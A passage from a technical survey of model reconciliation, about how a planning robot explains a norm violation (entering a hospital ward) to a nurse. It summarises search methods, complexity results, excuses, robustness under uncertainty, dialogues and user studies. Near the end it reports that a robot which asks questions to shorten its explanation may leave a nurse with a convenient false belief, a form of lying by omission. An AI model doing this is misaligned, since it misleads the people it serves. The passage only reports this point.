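Each step of either search requires a planner to prove that a plan is optimal, which takes most of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues propose a faster, approximate version of the first search that uses three easier checks. The robot's plan must work in the corrected model. Either that plan must also have a lower cost than before, or the plan the person originally expected must no longer work. Every action in the robot's plan must also contribute something that a later action or the goal requires.

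The approximate search is poorly suited to norm violations. Suppose the robot tells the nurse only that the corridor is blocked. This correction passes all three checks, because driving through the ward works, the corridor plan the nurse expected no longer works, and the single action in the robot's plan delivers the medicine. The search therefore returns this one correction, with or without the penalty, even though the lift is still available in the nurse's model. It rules out the person's preferred alternative but ignores the second best, which may be good enough only when the complaint is about a wasted step.

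### How the searches performed in 2017

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on twelve problems from three standard planning domains: stacking blocks (BlocksWorld), delivering packages (Logistics) and exploring with a rover (Rover). They created the human's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's. None of the problems included norms.

| Domain | Differences | Minimally complete | Time, seconds | Minimally monotonic | Time, seconds |
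|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2 to 3 | 12 to 127 | 3 to 5 | 305 to 1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1 to 2 | 13 to 105 | 1 to 2 | 2,018 to 3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4 to 5 | 71 to 100 | 4 to 5 | 9 to 14 |

The smallest explanation can be much shorter than the full list of differences, but this depends on the problem. In BlocksWorld and Rover, the explanation could leave out most of the differences. In Logistics, nearly every difference mattered, so the shortest explanation included all of them or all but one. This also made the monotonic search quick there, because putting back almost any mistake spoiled the robot's plan, leaving few combinations to test. The approximate search returned only 3 corrections for two Logistics problems that needed 5, so its explanations can be incomplete on ordinary planning problems too.

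In BlocksWorld, the plan patch explanations had between 4 and 8 items, more than the minimally complete explanations, even though plan patch explanations were not guaranteed to be complete.

Computing time was the bigger problem. On one BlocksWorld problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with 3 differences, 109 with 5, 600 with 7 and 6,850 (nearly two hours) with 10. On an easier problem, the time rose from 2 seconds to 48 over the same range. Ten differences allow 1,024 combinations, and each further difference doubles that number. The monotonic search skipped combinations that contain a harmful set, so it had to examine only 32 to 128 of the 1,024.

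Hardware and planners have both improved, so these times don't show the limit of what a robot can do today. Their growth with the number of disagreements matters more, because a nurse and a robot with different pictures of a whole hospital could easily disagree about more than ten things.

### Why the problem is hard

Some of that growth is inherent in the problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that deciding whether a small enough explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in this class have a "there is" followed by a "for all". Here, there must be a set of at most k corrections such that, for all alternative plans, the robot's plan is at least as good. Problems in the class NP have only the "there is" part, and computer scientists generally expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder.

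The two parts correspond to choosing the corrections and checking whether a better plan is still available after them. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) gives these jobs to separate agents in a Stackelberg planning problem, where a leader acts first and a follower responds. The leader chooses corrections, up to a set limit, and the follower checks whether they are enough. In the hospital example, if the leader chose only "the corridor is blocked", the follower could still find a plan that uses the lift. If the leader also chose the correction about the lift, the follower would find nothing better than the ward.

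They also translate the problem into FOND planning, which deals with actions with several possible outcomes. With either translation, a designer can use existing planning software instead of writing a special search. Sreedharan and Bercher argue that this is overdue, because most methods still search blindly through the sets of corrections, one size at a time, and the few rules for guiding the search are rudimentary.

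### Letting a logic solver choose the corrections

Another approach avoids searching through models. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) write each model as a set of logical statements. They then look for the smallest set of statements from the robot's model that, when added to the person's model, makes a chosen conclusion follow. To explain why a plan of n steps is optimal, they use the conclusion that no shorter plan reaches the goal. To explain a norm violation, they could use the conclusion that no plan reaches the goal without one, although they did not try this.

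Their algorithm first removes from the person's statements whatever contradicts the robot's. It then repeats three steps:

1. Propose the smallest set of corrections that includes at least one from every list collected so far. There are no lists at first, so the first proposal is empty.
2. Ask a solver whether the conclusion follows once the person accepts the proposal. If it does, stop.
3. If it doesn't, add as many of the robot's other statements as possible while the conclusion still fails. The statements left over form a new list, and any successful explanation must include at least one of them.

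A set that contains at least one member of every list is called a hitting set, hence the paper's title. This method improves on trying sets by size because each failure rules out many other proposals.

On the hospital map, the initial clean-up removes all five of the nurse's disputed beliefs because the robot's model contradicts each of them. The first proposal fails because the corridor might be open. It would still fail even if the nurse accepted every correction except "the corridor is blocked", so that correction goes in a list by itself. The second and third proposals fail in the same way over the lift and the steps. The fourth proposal contains all three corrections and succeeds.

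These are the same three corrections as in the minimally monotonic explanation. They match because the clean-up has removed the nurse's false belief that the gate is locked, so the explanation can't rely on it, and because in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some statements still follows when one adds more. Vasileiou and colleagues compare their smallest explanation to both the minimally complete and the minimally monotonic type, but these two types differ when a person has false beliefs that happen to help the robot, as the nurse does here.

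The new algorithm was compared with the 2017 search on twelve problems. When the person's model lacked only one precondition or one effect per action, the two took about the same time. When the model lacked several of both, the 2017 search exceeded the 1,500-second limit on all twelve problems, while the new algorithm solved each in 0.2 to 137 seconds.

*A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, had more mixed results. The 2017 search was often faster than the logic-based method when the explanation was short. For a 6-step BlocksWorld plan, the search's time rose from 0.5 to 500 seconds as the explanation grew from 2 corrections to 10, while the logic-based method took about 1 second throughout. But the logic-based method slowed down as plans got longer. With an explanation of 2 corrections,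 it took 1 second for a 6-step plan and 70 seconds for a 26-step plan, which the 2017 search still handled in 1 second.

Vasileiou and colleagues then noticed that in almost all of their test problems, the person's model contained no plan shorter than the robot's. This matters a great deal for the nurse, because the simulated people doubted that the robot's plan would work, but hardly any of them believed in a better one. So the researchers built new problems in which the person's model did contain shorter plans, which would fail in reality. Of all the timing tests, the one on these new problems is the closest to a charge of avoidable violation, although it concerns plan length instead of a norm.

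| Shorter plans that only the person believes in | 2017 search, seconds | Logic-based method, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 50 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,231 | 11 |
| 8 | Over 1,500 | 104 |
| 10 | Over 1,500 | 841 |

The times are for the first of four problems, and those for the other three were similar. The explanations also became longer from row to row, so the extra plans don't account for all of the increase in time. They do seem to account for much of it, because the 2017 search took only about 10 seconds to find an explanation of 6 corrections in the earlier test and over 1,200 seconds here. Either method can easily handle two mistaken alternatives, as in the hospital, but ten are a challenge for both. The logic-based method's time was still growing about eightfold with every two plans added.

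The logic-based method is fast partly because it takes a shortcut. Before it searches, it corrects everything in the person's model that conflicts with carrying out the robot's plan, so the explanation can include unnecessary corrections. Unlike the 2017 shortcut, which can make explanations too weak, this one can make them too long. That is the safer error when the explanation has to rule out every alternative.

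### Plans with continuous quantities

The hospital example has only facts that are true or false. Real robots also have to account for quantities such as battery charge and travel time. Planning with both is called hybrid planning, and in general it is much harder.

In their 2022 paper, Vasileiou and colleagues applied their method to eight hybrid domains, including a rover with solar panels and a spacecraft making a powered descent. Most explanations took less than a second, and the slowest took 38 seconds. But they show only that the robot's plan works. Solvers of the type used cannot in general prove that a hybrid plan is optimal, so the researchers did not try to rule out better plans. Showing that the plan works is of little use to the nurse, who has just seen the robot drive through the ward.

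*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a doctoral thesis, comes closer to what the nurse needs. It deals with a person who believes that a plan exists when the robot's model contains none. In one example, a warehouse robot has to take a box to a certain cell of a grid. It has 10 units of charge and normally uses 2 per cell, but it uses 4 where there is spilled oil. It can recharge at one cell. The person doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles.

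Sarwar's program works through the person's possible routes one at a time:

1. Find a route on the person's map, ignoring the battery.
2. Look for the same route on the robot's map. If an obstacle is in the way, report it and drop every route that makes the same move.
3. Otherwise, check the battery using the person's own figures. If the charge would run out, the person has no reason to believe in this route, so drop it.
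4. Otherwise, check the battery using the robot's figures. The charge must run out somewhere, because the robot's model contains no plan. Report the stretch of the route responsible, and drop every route that includes it.

Step 2 comes before the battery checks because comparing maps is faster than solving equations about charge. In one case, the person expects the robot to reach the charger through a cell that contains an obstacle. When told about the obstacle, they then expect it to go through the oil, but the battery would run out before the robot reached the charger on that route.

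Removing a single route took 0.2 seconds on average. Removing all of them took 1,387 seconds on average over twelve tests, but that figure is misleading because nine of the tests finished in under 4 seconds. The program slows down when long routes are allowed. In one warehouse problem, a limit of 7 moves gave 3 routes and took 1 second, while a limit of 15 moves gave 98,862 routes and took 13,119 seconds, or more than three and a half hours.

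In that last test, the program reported 3 impossible moves and 41,513 stretches of route on which the battery would fail. Each is a correct reason why some route doesn't work, but no person could use the list, and a few sentences about the oil would cover most of it. Sarwar's method doesn't look for the smallest set of corrections. Correcting the person's figures for battery use would rule out many routes at once, but the method doesn't do this yet. The number of reasons depends heavily on their form. "The lift is out of order" rules out every plan that uses the lift, whereas a route-by-route explanation has to cover each of those plans separately.

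## Showing that no violation-free plan exists

Someone who tells the robot "You could have avoided it" is claiming that a violation-free plan exists, and the robot can answer by showing that none does. It can treat the norm as a hard constraint, a condition that every plan must satisfy, and check whether any plan remains. This check doesn't require assigning a penalty to violations.

### The norm as a hard constraint

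In the hospital example, a designer can rule out the violation by deleting the action of driving through the ward. The task becomes "deliver the medicine without entering the quiet ward". The nurse's model still contains a solution, because the robot can take the corridor or the lift. The task is unsolvable in the robot's model, since no sequence of actions achieves the goal. An explanation succeeds if it changes the nurse's model so that the task is unsolvable there too.

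The penalty version gives the same verdict if the penalty outweighs any detour, and a formula shows how large it has to be. Let v be the cost of the best plan that violates the norm, before adding the penalty p. Let f be the cost of the best violation-free plan, which is infinite if there isn't one. A robot that uses a penalty enters the ward when

v + p < f.

Under a hard constraint, the violation was unavoidable only if f is infinite. The two versions disagree when f is finite but greater than v + p. For them to agree, the penalty must be above 2 in the hospital and above 106 on the map where the drive costs 110.

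Researchers convert between the two versions in both directions. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026) turns a constraint into a cost. If a constrained task has no plan, the paper sets the difference in quality higher than any real plan could make it. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2025) turns "why not?" questions into claims such as "no plan costs less than X" or "no plan reaches the goal". In the hospital, "no plan costs less than 100" and "no plan avoids the ward" are equivalent, but a nurse who has never heard of the penalty would understand only the second.

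The versions also disagree when the robot could have kept the norm by breaking a more important one. Suppose again that the lift works but a more important norm reserves it for patients, now with a penalty of 1,000. The robot still chooses the ward, with a total of 104 against 1,005 for the lift. But "deliver without entering the ward" is solvable, because the robot could have taken the lift, so "I could not have stayed out of the ward" would be false. The robot can truthfully say that it could not both stay out of the ward and leave the lift to patients. To test a claim like this, a designer should turn the norm the robot broke and every more important norm it kept into constraints, and leave out the less important ones.

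A hard constraint can show that the robot had to enter the ward, but not that it had to behave as it did once inside. The same proof would cover a robot that crossed in two minutes and one that spent an hour wandering among the beds, whereas comparing the costs of their plans would distinguish them.

### One route or every route

If the robot rules out only one route at a time, the nurse can keep asking about others. The robot can answer "why not the lift?" by saying that the lift is out of order, but the nurse can then ask about the corridor, and about the courtyard after learning that its gate is open.

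In *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021) define an explanation as answering a set of foils F if every plan in F fails in the person's model after the update. A narrow answer and a broad one then differ only in which plans F contains.

| The nurse's question | Plans in F | Facts the robot has to give |
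|---|---|---|
| Why not the lift? | Lift | Lift out of order |
| Why not the lift or the corridor? | Lift, corridor | Lift out of order, corridor blocked |
| Why not some route that avoids the ward? | Lift, corridor, courtyard | Lift out of order, corridor blocked, courtyard has only steps |

Checking a list of foils is much easier than checking all possible plans. A program can test a listed plan by running through its actions once, whereas proving that no plan exists can take an exhaustive search. In the setting that Sreedharan and colleagues study, two facts together also refute exactly the foils that at least one of them refutes alone. The task is then to find the set of facts that refutes every listed foil at the lowest total cost, and a program can approximate this greedily by repeatedly choosing the fact with the lowest cost per foil refuted. In tests on rover problems with four foils,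 an exact search took 204 seconds on average and the greedy search took 49, but the greedy search's explanations cost about 5% more.

The 2021 paper also covers foils that would work but cost more than the robot's plan, such as using the lift reserved for patients. Once the nurse knows about the reservation and accepts its weight, the lift costs 1,005 in the nurse's model and is no longer a better option than the ward. Facts can interact when costs are involved, so the greedy program is no longer guaranteed to find an explanation close to the lowest-cost one.

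A list is incomplete because people don't name every plan they would accept. In a task like Sarwar's largest warehouse test, nobody will ask about every route individually.

### Finding the subgoal the robot cannot reach

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?*, developed a way to rule out every plan with reasoning that a person can follow. Earlier programs could prove a task unsolvable, but their proofs were designed for other programs to check. The 2019 method draws on psychological research showing that people break long tasks into subgoals. In one example, a taxi service refuses to collect four people in one taxi because any plan would at some point put three passengers in it, and a new city regulation limits it to two.

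The hospital map needs a little more detail to have subgoals. Suppose the patient's room is in the east wing. Each route now takes the robot from the pharmacy to the east wing, where it drives to the room and hands over the medicine. The action of driving through the ward is still deleted. The method has three steps:

1. Find the simplest version of the task that is still unsolvable.
2. Take a slightly simpler version, which does have plans, and list in order the subgoals that all of its plans share.
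3. Go back to the unsolvable version and report the first of those subgoals that the robot cannot reach.

The program simplifies a task by deleting facts from the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. An action with fewer preconditions can be used in more situations, so deleting facts can add plans but never remove any. So if a simplified version has no plan, the full version has none either.

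When the program drops all five disputed facts, the corridor, the lift and the courtyard are all usable. It then restores facts, with the values they have in the robot's model, until no route is left. The smallest set that does this contains three facts, namely that the corridor is blocked, that the lift is out of order and that the courtyard has only steps. The gate is open in the robot's model, so restoring that fact would not close any route, and the storeroom light is still irrelevant.

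This version has no plans to take subgoals from, so step 2 uses a simpler one. If the program drops the fact about the lift again, the robot can ride to the east wing, drive to the room and hand over the medicine, and every plan has to achieve these three subgoals in that order. In step 3, the program restores the fact about the lift and tests each subgoal along with those before it, since the robot might be able to achieve them separately but not in the right order. The first subgoal, reaching the east wing, fails, so the robot can say, "The corridor is blocked, the lift is out of order and the courtyard has only steps, so I could not reach the east wing without going through the ward."

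These corrections again match the minimally monotonic explanation, because the program has dropped the gate from the task. The 2019 method assumes that the person's model is the robot's model with some facts missing, but the nurse has some facts wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues showed in 2021 that the approach still works in this case. Once the nurse is right about the three facts, their model contains no route, whatever they believe about the other two.

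*Why Can’t You Do That HAL?* contains no experiments with norms, but it covers a closely related idea called plan advice, which is any condition a user places on acceptable plans. In one example, a mission controller asks a rover why it doesn't collect a rock sample at one waypoint and a soil sample at another. The program treats this as advice that allows every plan containing both actions, in any order and with anything in between. It adds the advice to the task, finds that no plan is left, and explains that some of the ground is impassable and the rover can't reach the rock. A foil that spells out a whole plan is a special case of advice that allows only that plan. "Stay out of the ward" is much broader advice, and the robot can deliver the medicine only without it.

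The advice can in principle also be a formula in linear temporal logic, the language in which Kasenberg and colleagues wrote their shopping robot's norms. The program converts the formula into a small automaton that tracks whether the plan has complied so far. The program never drops the facts that describe the automaton, so its simplifications can't remove the rule.

The timing tests resemble a norm violation more closely than most work in this field. In five standard planning domains, the researchers took solvable problems and forbade something that every plan needed, just as the norm forbids the only usable route on the robot's map. Average explanation times in these domains ranged from 8 to 264 seconds. In three domains with harder problems, from a competition on unsolvable tasks, they ranged from 8 to 34 minutes. The amount of detail the program could leave out varied a lot. Measured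 by how often the relevant facts appear in the task description, an explanation in a satellite domain scored 6, against 44 for the whole model, while one in a domain called Bottleneck scored 61 against 66. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) extends the idea to tasks with continuous quantities, using waypoints that every plan has to pass.

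### Which explanations people chose

The 2019 researchers recruited about 120 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them a conversation about moving a package. In one version, Bob presents a convoluted plan involving several trucks and a train, and Alice asks him to send the package by plane. Bob has to explain that no such plan works because the trucks don't have enough fuel to get the package to the airport. Participants chose the explanation they preferred, and the researchers excluded participants who failed a control question.

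| What the explanation contains | First study, 39 people | Second study, 60 people |
|---|---|---|
| The unreachable subgoal (the airport) | 51% | 31% |
| The subgoal and one example of a failed plan | 44% | 44% |
| Failed plans only | 5% (three plans) | 25% (one plan) |

People clearly disliked a list of failed plans. The evidence that they preferred explanations naming the subgoal is weaker. Two of the three options named it, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time, compared with the 75% who did in the second study. The most popular choice in that study was a subgoal with an example. The study measured which explanation people liked, not what they understood, and Bob had not broken any rule.

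### Less detail for people who know less

Dropping facts also lets a robot fit an explanation to what the listener already knows. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati first proposed this in *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (2018), and their 2021 paper develops it. The person's foil shows which facts are missing from their model. In the paper's example, a rover has to recharge at its base before it can sample a rock. A newcomer asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. That plan works only if the battery requirement is dropped from the task, so the rover explains the requirement. An engineer who asks why it doesn't recharge from its solar panels on the way evidently knows about the battery and only needs to hear that the panels are not active.

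In the hospital, a nurse who asks "why not take the lift?" needs to know that it is out of order. A technician who asks "why not restart the lift and take it?" already knows that, and needs to know why a restart would fail. A designer can also have the program try facts that anyone can understand, such as where medicine belongs, before technical ones, such as where a gripper can hold a bottle.

In a small experiment, Sreedharan and colleagues had 28 students play a box-pushing game without telling them what the moves did. Whenever a player tried an impossible move, the program used either the full description of the game or a simplified one to explain why it failed. Players who saw the simplified description finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others, and reported about half the mental demand.

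The 2025 paper reports a larger study, with 180 people in six groups of 30. They read an explanation of why a traveller could not complete a journey within an hour, and then had to work out how to speed it up. One group received the full description of the task, at 4,596 characters. Another received a 1,493-character version that left out unneeded facts, irrelevant actions and chance events, and covered only the subgoal of reaching the airport terminal instead of the whole trip. With the short version, 22 people submitted a valid and correct answer, in 238 seconds on average, compared with 18 people and 394 seconds with the full description. When the explanation kept the other simplifications but covered the whole trip, the number fell to 17, which is some support for explaining through subgoals.

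The full description nevertheless had the highest satisfaction rating, at 90% compared with 85% for the short one. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that its length may have impressed people even though it slowed them down. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the preferences from 2019.

### What would have let the robot comply

Besides explaining why no plan would have worked, the robot can name a change that would have made one work. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues call such a change an excuse in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010). In their example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. Its excuse is that it could do the job if the door were unlocked.

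An excuse changes the starting situation, but it must not change facts that could themselves satisfy part of the goal. Otherwise "I could tidy the table if it were already tidy" would count as an excuse. Göbelbecker and colleagues also don't accept dropping a goal as an excuse. The system in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* does suggest goals to give up, which suits someone planning ahead. But if a robot has already entered a ward, "I could have done it if the ward had not been off limits" doesn't excuse the violation.

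Göbelbecker and colleagues grade excuses:

- An excuse is acceptable if no part of it would be enough by itself.
- An acceptable excuse is good if no better one accounts for it. Two excuses that account for each other can both be good, as when each of two locked rooms contains the key to the other.
- A good excuse is perfect if it has the lowest cost, given a cost for changing each fact.

With the ward off limits, the robot's model contains three acceptable excuses: the corridor could have been clear, the lift could have been working, or the courtyard could have had a ramp. Suppose the robot could restart the lift if it had a key card. "If I had had the card" is then a better excuse than "if the lift had been working", because it explains how the lift could have been working. Suppose also that only a trolley blocks the corridor. A designer might set the cost of moving the trolley at 1, of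 supplying a card at 5 and of building a ramp at 500. The perfect excuse is then "if someone had moved the trolley".

To prove that the violation was unavoidable, the robot has to rule out every violation-free route, so the nurse needs all three facts. An excuse needs only one fact because it only has to make one such route possible.

Ordinary planning software can find excuses. The program adds special actions that change facts, allows them only before the robot's first real action, and penalizes them so heavily that the planner uses as few as it can. The excuse consists of the changes the planner makes with these actions. Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this on standard problems they had made unsolvable by deleting facts. A planner that wasn't required to find the excuse with the lowest total penalty usually needed only seconds, though some storage problems took over ten minutes and the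 largest exceeded the half-hour limit.

Krarup and colleagues use abstraction for a similar purpose, and found that people also explain differences between plans this way. Their method drops restrictions until the constrained task can be done as efficiently as the original. If two trucks would take equally long without a bridge's weight limit, the limit is why one of them takes longer.

An excuse is a weak defence. It comes from the robot's model alone, so "if someone had moved the trolley" doesn't address the nurse's belief that the lift was running. *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?* raises a similar objection, that an excuse may not be enough to explain why a complex task was unsolvable. An excuse also shows only that the robot could have complied after the change, not that it would have. If the trolley had been blocking a detour with a cost of 110, a robot with a penalty of 100 for violating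 the norm would still have gone through the ward after the trolley was moved. Before offering an excuse, the robot should make the change in its model, plan again and check that the new plan keeps the norm.

In the hospital it does, because the route through a clear corridor has a cost of 3 and the route through the ward has a cost of 104. After giving the nurse the three facts and the subgoal it couldn't reach, the robot can add that it would have taken the corridor if someone had moved the trolley. The nurse, or whoever left the trolley there, can then clear the corridor before the next delivery.

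## Explaining without knowing what the person believes

So far, the robot has estimated the nurse's model accurately. Suppose instead that its estimate is wrong. The nurse walked past the blocked corridor this morning but has not heard that the lift is out of order. The robot assumes that the nurse read a notice about the lift and knows nothing about the corridor.

| | Robot's estimate | Nurse's actual model |
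|---|---|---|
| Violation-free plans at first | Corridor (3) | Lift (5) |
| Violation-free plans after "the corridor is blocked" | None | Lift (5) |

The robot says "The corridor is blocked" because that is the smallest complete explanation under its estimate of what the nurse believes. But the nurse already knew that, had the lift in mind, and still believes the lift is available. The robot says nothing more because, by its own calculation, it has answered the objection.

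### One explanation for every model the nurse might have

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation*, let the robot consider many possible versions of the person's model. They split the estimate into items the person definitely believes and items the person may or may not believe. Each uncertain item f has a probability p(f) of being in the person's model. With k uncertain items there are 2ᵏ possible models, and the likelihood of a model m is

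L(m) = ∏ p(f) for the uncertain items in m × ∏ (1 − p(f)) for those not in m.

The robustness R(E) of an explanation E is the total likelihood of the models in which E is complete. If R(E) = 1, E is complete whichever of these models the person has, and Sreedharan and colleagues call it a conformant explanation.

In the original hospital example, the nurse thinks the corridor is open and the gate is locked. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the nurse has heard about the lift, and gives "the nurse thinks the lift works" a probability of 0.7.

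| Corrections | If the nurse thinks the lift works (0.7) | If the nurse has heard (0.3) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Corridor blocked | Fails | Complete | 0.3 |
| Lift out of order | Fails | Fails | 0 |
| Both | Complete | Complete | 1 |

The robot should therefore mention both. If the nurse had already heard about the lift, half of the explanation is redundant.

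Checking every possible model would quickly become slow, so the program checks only two. In the most permissive model, every uncertain item that could help a plan is true and every one that could hinder it is false. The most restrictive model reverses these values. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one, it is optimal in every model in between, because none of them allows a plan that the permissive model rules out. In the hospital, the lift works in the permissive model. Once the robot has corrected both beliefs, that model has no plan without a violation, so the restrictive model has none either.

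With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds on average, compared with 936 seconds for searching each model separately. With two models, it saved no time. These tests, like all the others in this section, involved no norms.

The minimally monotonic explanation is also the smallest robust explanation when the robot knows which five facts the nurse might have wrong, but not which of them the nurse does have wrong. The explanation then has to work for all 32 combinations of mistakes, which is the same as requiring it to stay complete whatever the nurse learns later. In this example, it again consists of the corridor, the lift and the steps.

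The same method can produce one explanation for several people. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a search-and-rescue robot has to justify its route to a commander outside the building and a teammate inside. The robot gives three corrections, one of which only the teammate needs. A hospital robot could explain itself to everyone at a nurses' station this way, though some of them would hear things they already know.

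A robustness of 1 covers only the models on the robot's list of possible models. If a porter has told the nurse that the courtyard gate is open, and the robot never considered that the nurse might know this, the nurse's model is not on the list. The robot will correct the two beliefs about the corridor and the lift with apparent certainty, but the nurse will still ask about the courtyard.

### Asking first

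Sreedharan and colleagues say that redundant corrections can annoy people and may lower their trust in the robot. The robot can avoid such corrections by asking about each uncertain item and correcting it only if necessary. They call the resulting conversation plan a conditional explanation. It sets each question or correction based on the answers so far.

In the hospital, the robot tells the nurse that the corridor is blocked and asks whether they think the lift is working. If they say no, the explanation ends there. If they say yes, the robot adds that the lift is out of order. The exchange therefore has two or three items, whereas the conformant explanation always has two. When only one fact is uncertain, asking about it can't make the exchange shorter, but it does avoid telling the nurse something they already know.

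Asking saves effort when one answer makes several corrections unnecessary. In one exchange, the rescue robot asks the commander whether they are aware that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says yes, and the robot realises that its plan is already optimal in every model the commander might still have. (A question worded like that also gives the fact away. If the commander had said no, they would have just learned about the collapse.)

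The program chooses its questions by comparing the conversations that could follow each answer. It adds the lower cost to γ times the higher cost, where γ is between 0 and 1. A low γ favours questions that might end the conversation quickly, even if the other answer would prolong it.

Sreedharan and colleagues note that when a robot asks questions so it can say less, it is exploiting gaps in the person's knowledge, and that some would call this lying by omission. If the nurse says they think the courtyard gate is locked, the robot can omit the steps from its explanation and leave the nurse with a convenient false belief.

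### Stopping early

A robot short of time can give a partial explanation with a robustness below 1. In the hospital, saying "the corridor is blocked" would leave a 70% chance that the nurse still believes the robot could have avoided the violation. A partial explanation is therefore a poor choice when the complaint is about a broken rule.

The other option is to give up on finding the shortest explanation. In the anytime search of Sreedharan and colleagues, the robot makes assumptions about what the person believes and follows one line of corrections until its plan is optimal. It then asks the person whether the assumptions were right. If they were, the robot can use the explanation at once or keep looking for a shorter one. If not, it uses the answers to rule out some possibilities and continues searching.

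Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) compared the three approaches on 30 standard planning problems. A program played the person, and the robot was unsure about three items, which gives eight possible models. The results below are averages of the published figures.

| Approach | Questions | Corrections | Total | Time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One explanation for all models | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 253 |
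| Asking first | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 387 |
| First result of the anytime search | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 20 |

Of the 3.7 corrections in the first row, 1.7 concerned items the person might already have had right. Asking first reduced the number of corrections, but the added questions outnumbered the corrections avoided. The anytime search was far quicker, and its exchanges were hardly longer on average, but it doesn't guarantee quality. For one block-stacking problem, it gave nine corrections when two would have been enough.

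### Letting objections reveal beliefs

All three approaches need a list of things the person might believe, but the method in *On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) does not. The robot starts with no information about the person's model and infers what it needs from the person's objections. The robot's model and the person's model are both logic programs, or sets of rules that a solver can use to derive plans.

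The dialogue consists of rounds. In each one the robot makes a proposal, which is its plan together with a set of corrections, and the person evaluates it and gives one of four responses:

- The plan is optimal in their corrected model, so they accept it.
- Some of the corrections don't apply, because their model was already right on those points.
- The plan doesn't work in their corrected model, for reasons they list.
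- They still have a better plan, which they describe.

The robot learns a lot from the fourth response, which is a foil. It tests the foil in its own model and works out which corrections to the person's model would remove the foil from it. It then queues the possible proposals and tries the smallest first.

Dung and Son measure a plan's cost by its length, but with a penalty for the norm the hospital dialogue would go like this:

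1. The robot proposes the ward with no corrections. The nurse answers that the corridor is better.
2. The robot finds that this plan fails because the corridor is blocked, and says so. The nurse answers that the lift is better.
3. The robot adds that the lift is out of order. The nurse accepts.

A nurse who already knew about the corridor would have mentioned the lift in the first round. The robot would then have corrected only the belief about the lift, avoiding the mistake described at the start of this section.

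The robot learns only about beliefs that lead the person to object. In Dung and Son's example, block a is on block b and the robot has to put b on a. The person thinks this takes one step because they don't know that the robot must be holding a block before it can stack it. After two corrections, the person agrees that it takes four steps. They are still wrong about what the robot needs to unstack a block, but neither side notices because the error makes no difference to this task. In another task that Dung and Son describe, the same error would give the person a plan that doesn't work.

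The method assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and understand each other perfectly. It also assumes that the person's model is an approximation of the robot's, so every difference is the person's error. Dung and Son rely on this to argue that the dialogue ends. The robot never repeats a proposal, and there are finitely many possible corrections. Whenever the person objects to the plan, the robot can find a larger set of corrections that fits their model. In the worst case, the person ends up with the robot's entire model, in which the robot's plan is optimal by definition. If the robot were wrong and the lift was running, the same argument would guarantee that the nurse ends up believing it isn't.

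In tests on 12 problems, each with six kinds of error in the person's model, the dialogue took between one and seven rounds. The number of rounds depended little on the number of corrections, and one explanation with 41 corrections took only three rounds. Running times ranged from 2 seconds to over an hour, mostly because both sides, each played by a program, had to keep planning. A nurse can easily ask "why not the lift?", but probably won't find the optimal plan in every round or list exactly which of the robot's corrections were redundant.

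### Exchanging arguments

People in a dispute usually give reasons as well as naming alternatives. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) allows for this with a dialogue in which neither side has access to the other's beliefs. The dialogue has four moves: the person can query a claim, the robot can support it with an argument, either can refute the other's argument, and either can say that they understand. An argument here is a claim together with a minimal, consistent set of statements that proves it.

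If the nurse queries the claim that no route avoided the ward, the robot can support it with the facts about the corridor, the lift and the steps. The nurse might dispute the fact about the lift by saying that they rode in it ten minutes ago, an objection they couldn't make under any of the earlier methods. The robot may have a counterargument, such as a fault report from five minutes ago. The dialogue always ends because neither side may repeat an argument and each has a finite number of them.

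Vasileiou and colleagues also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, but success only requires the person to understand the robot's reasoning. The person's beliefs in this system are about what the robot believes, so the person can adopt the robot's statements without thinking them true. At the end, the nurse understands why the robot thought it couldn't avoid the ward, but may still think the robot was wrong about the lift.

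In one study, 97 people had to find out why a household robot had lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation based on what the researchers assumed participants knew. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions.

| | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
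| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

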